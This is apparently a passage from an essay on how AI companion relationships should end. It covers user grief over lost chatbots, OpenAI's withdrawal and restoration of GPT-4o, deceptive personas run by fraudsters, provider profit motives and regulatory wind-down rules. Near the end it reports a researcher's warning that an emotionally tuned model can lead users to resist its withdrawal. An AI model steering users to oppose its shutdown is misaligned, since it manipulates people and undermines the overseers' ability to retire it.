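Attachment to an honest helper is also a much smaller problem than attachment to a thief. It becomes dangerous if someone can impersonate the helper, as fraudsters do when they pose as police and offer to recover the stolen money. Victims should therefore be able to call the helper back on a number they have looked up themselves.

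### A sudden ending or a slow one

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how users describe losing an AI companion. They collected 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities and found that 10% of a sample of 500 were about such losses. In the relevant posts they analysed in depth, users who saw the companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who thought the loss could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

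People who choose to leave may already be readier to let go, so the choice itself may not bring the closure. Choosing to leave doesn't remove the pain, either. One married father deleted an app in which he played a prince protected by a female knight. He felt broken even though he knew that "she was just lines of code".

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was sudden and reversible, two of the features that seem to make an ending worse. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who wished for "a chance to say goodbye". After users protested, the company brought the model back for those who paid. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI announced a further withdrawal, this time from the interface that developers use. Because the earlier protest had succeeded, users had good reason to think another could.

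A gradual ending would give people time to say goodbye and find other company. That matters because companions can provide real relief. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But Chong's study of human breakups found that continued contact made attachment fade more slowly. A gradual ending may only prolong people's grief, and it gives a dishonest operator more time to exploit that grief.

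The choice becomes easier if different parts of the relationship can end at different times. The lie should stop at once, and so should any payment that depended on it. If a criminal runs the persona, contact should stop as soon as the victim can manage it, because every message is a risk. If a legitimate company runs it, the conversations could continue for a few weeks, until a fixed date, with the persona openly identified as an AI. The user could make the date earlier but not later, which would give her some control without making her decide again every night whether to stop.

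Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer prototypes along these lines. One is a cloud-shaped companion whose lifespan the user knows from the start. It helps her practise skills for human relationships and then ends. The researchers present it as a starting point for discussion and have not shown that it reduces grief. It also can't help a deceived user in the same way, because nobody told her at the start that the relationship would end.

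A company that was closing a service anyway could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning consenting users to an immediate farewell or a three-week ending, then measuring their distress and continued longing over the following months. It would also need to check whether users had moved to another companion, since someone who switched on the first evening might appear to have recovered quickly.

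### The provider's interest in keeping her

A company that profits from a relationship is poorly placed to judge how it should end. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a market report that GPT-4o gave the ChatGPT app its largest revenue spike yet. The report dates from the model's launch in May 2024, so the revenue may have had little to do with attachment. But companies know a popular model is worth money, and the return of GPT-4o to paying users showed that attached users can also be customers.

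Suppose 10,000 deceived users each pay $30 a month. If the company ends every persona on the day of disclosure, it earns nothing more from these users. A three-month farewell at the usual price would bring in up to $900,000. If the company instead offers to continue the relationship honestly and 40% accept for a year, it earns $1.44 million. Some of those users would be happy with their choice later, but the company would have the same financial incentive to make the offer to those who wouldn't be.

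Users' protests against losing an AI companion can't settle how to protect them, because a protest may show that they value the companion, that they depend on it, or both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to suit people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

A regulator could require the company to refund what users paid while deceived, and to charge nothing between disclosure and the end date. Users who wanted to continue could decide some weeks later, after talking to someone the company doesn't employ. This would remove most of the profit from a slow wind-down. But the company would then lose money by keeping the personas running and might shut them down overnight, so the rule would also need to set a minimum wind-down period.
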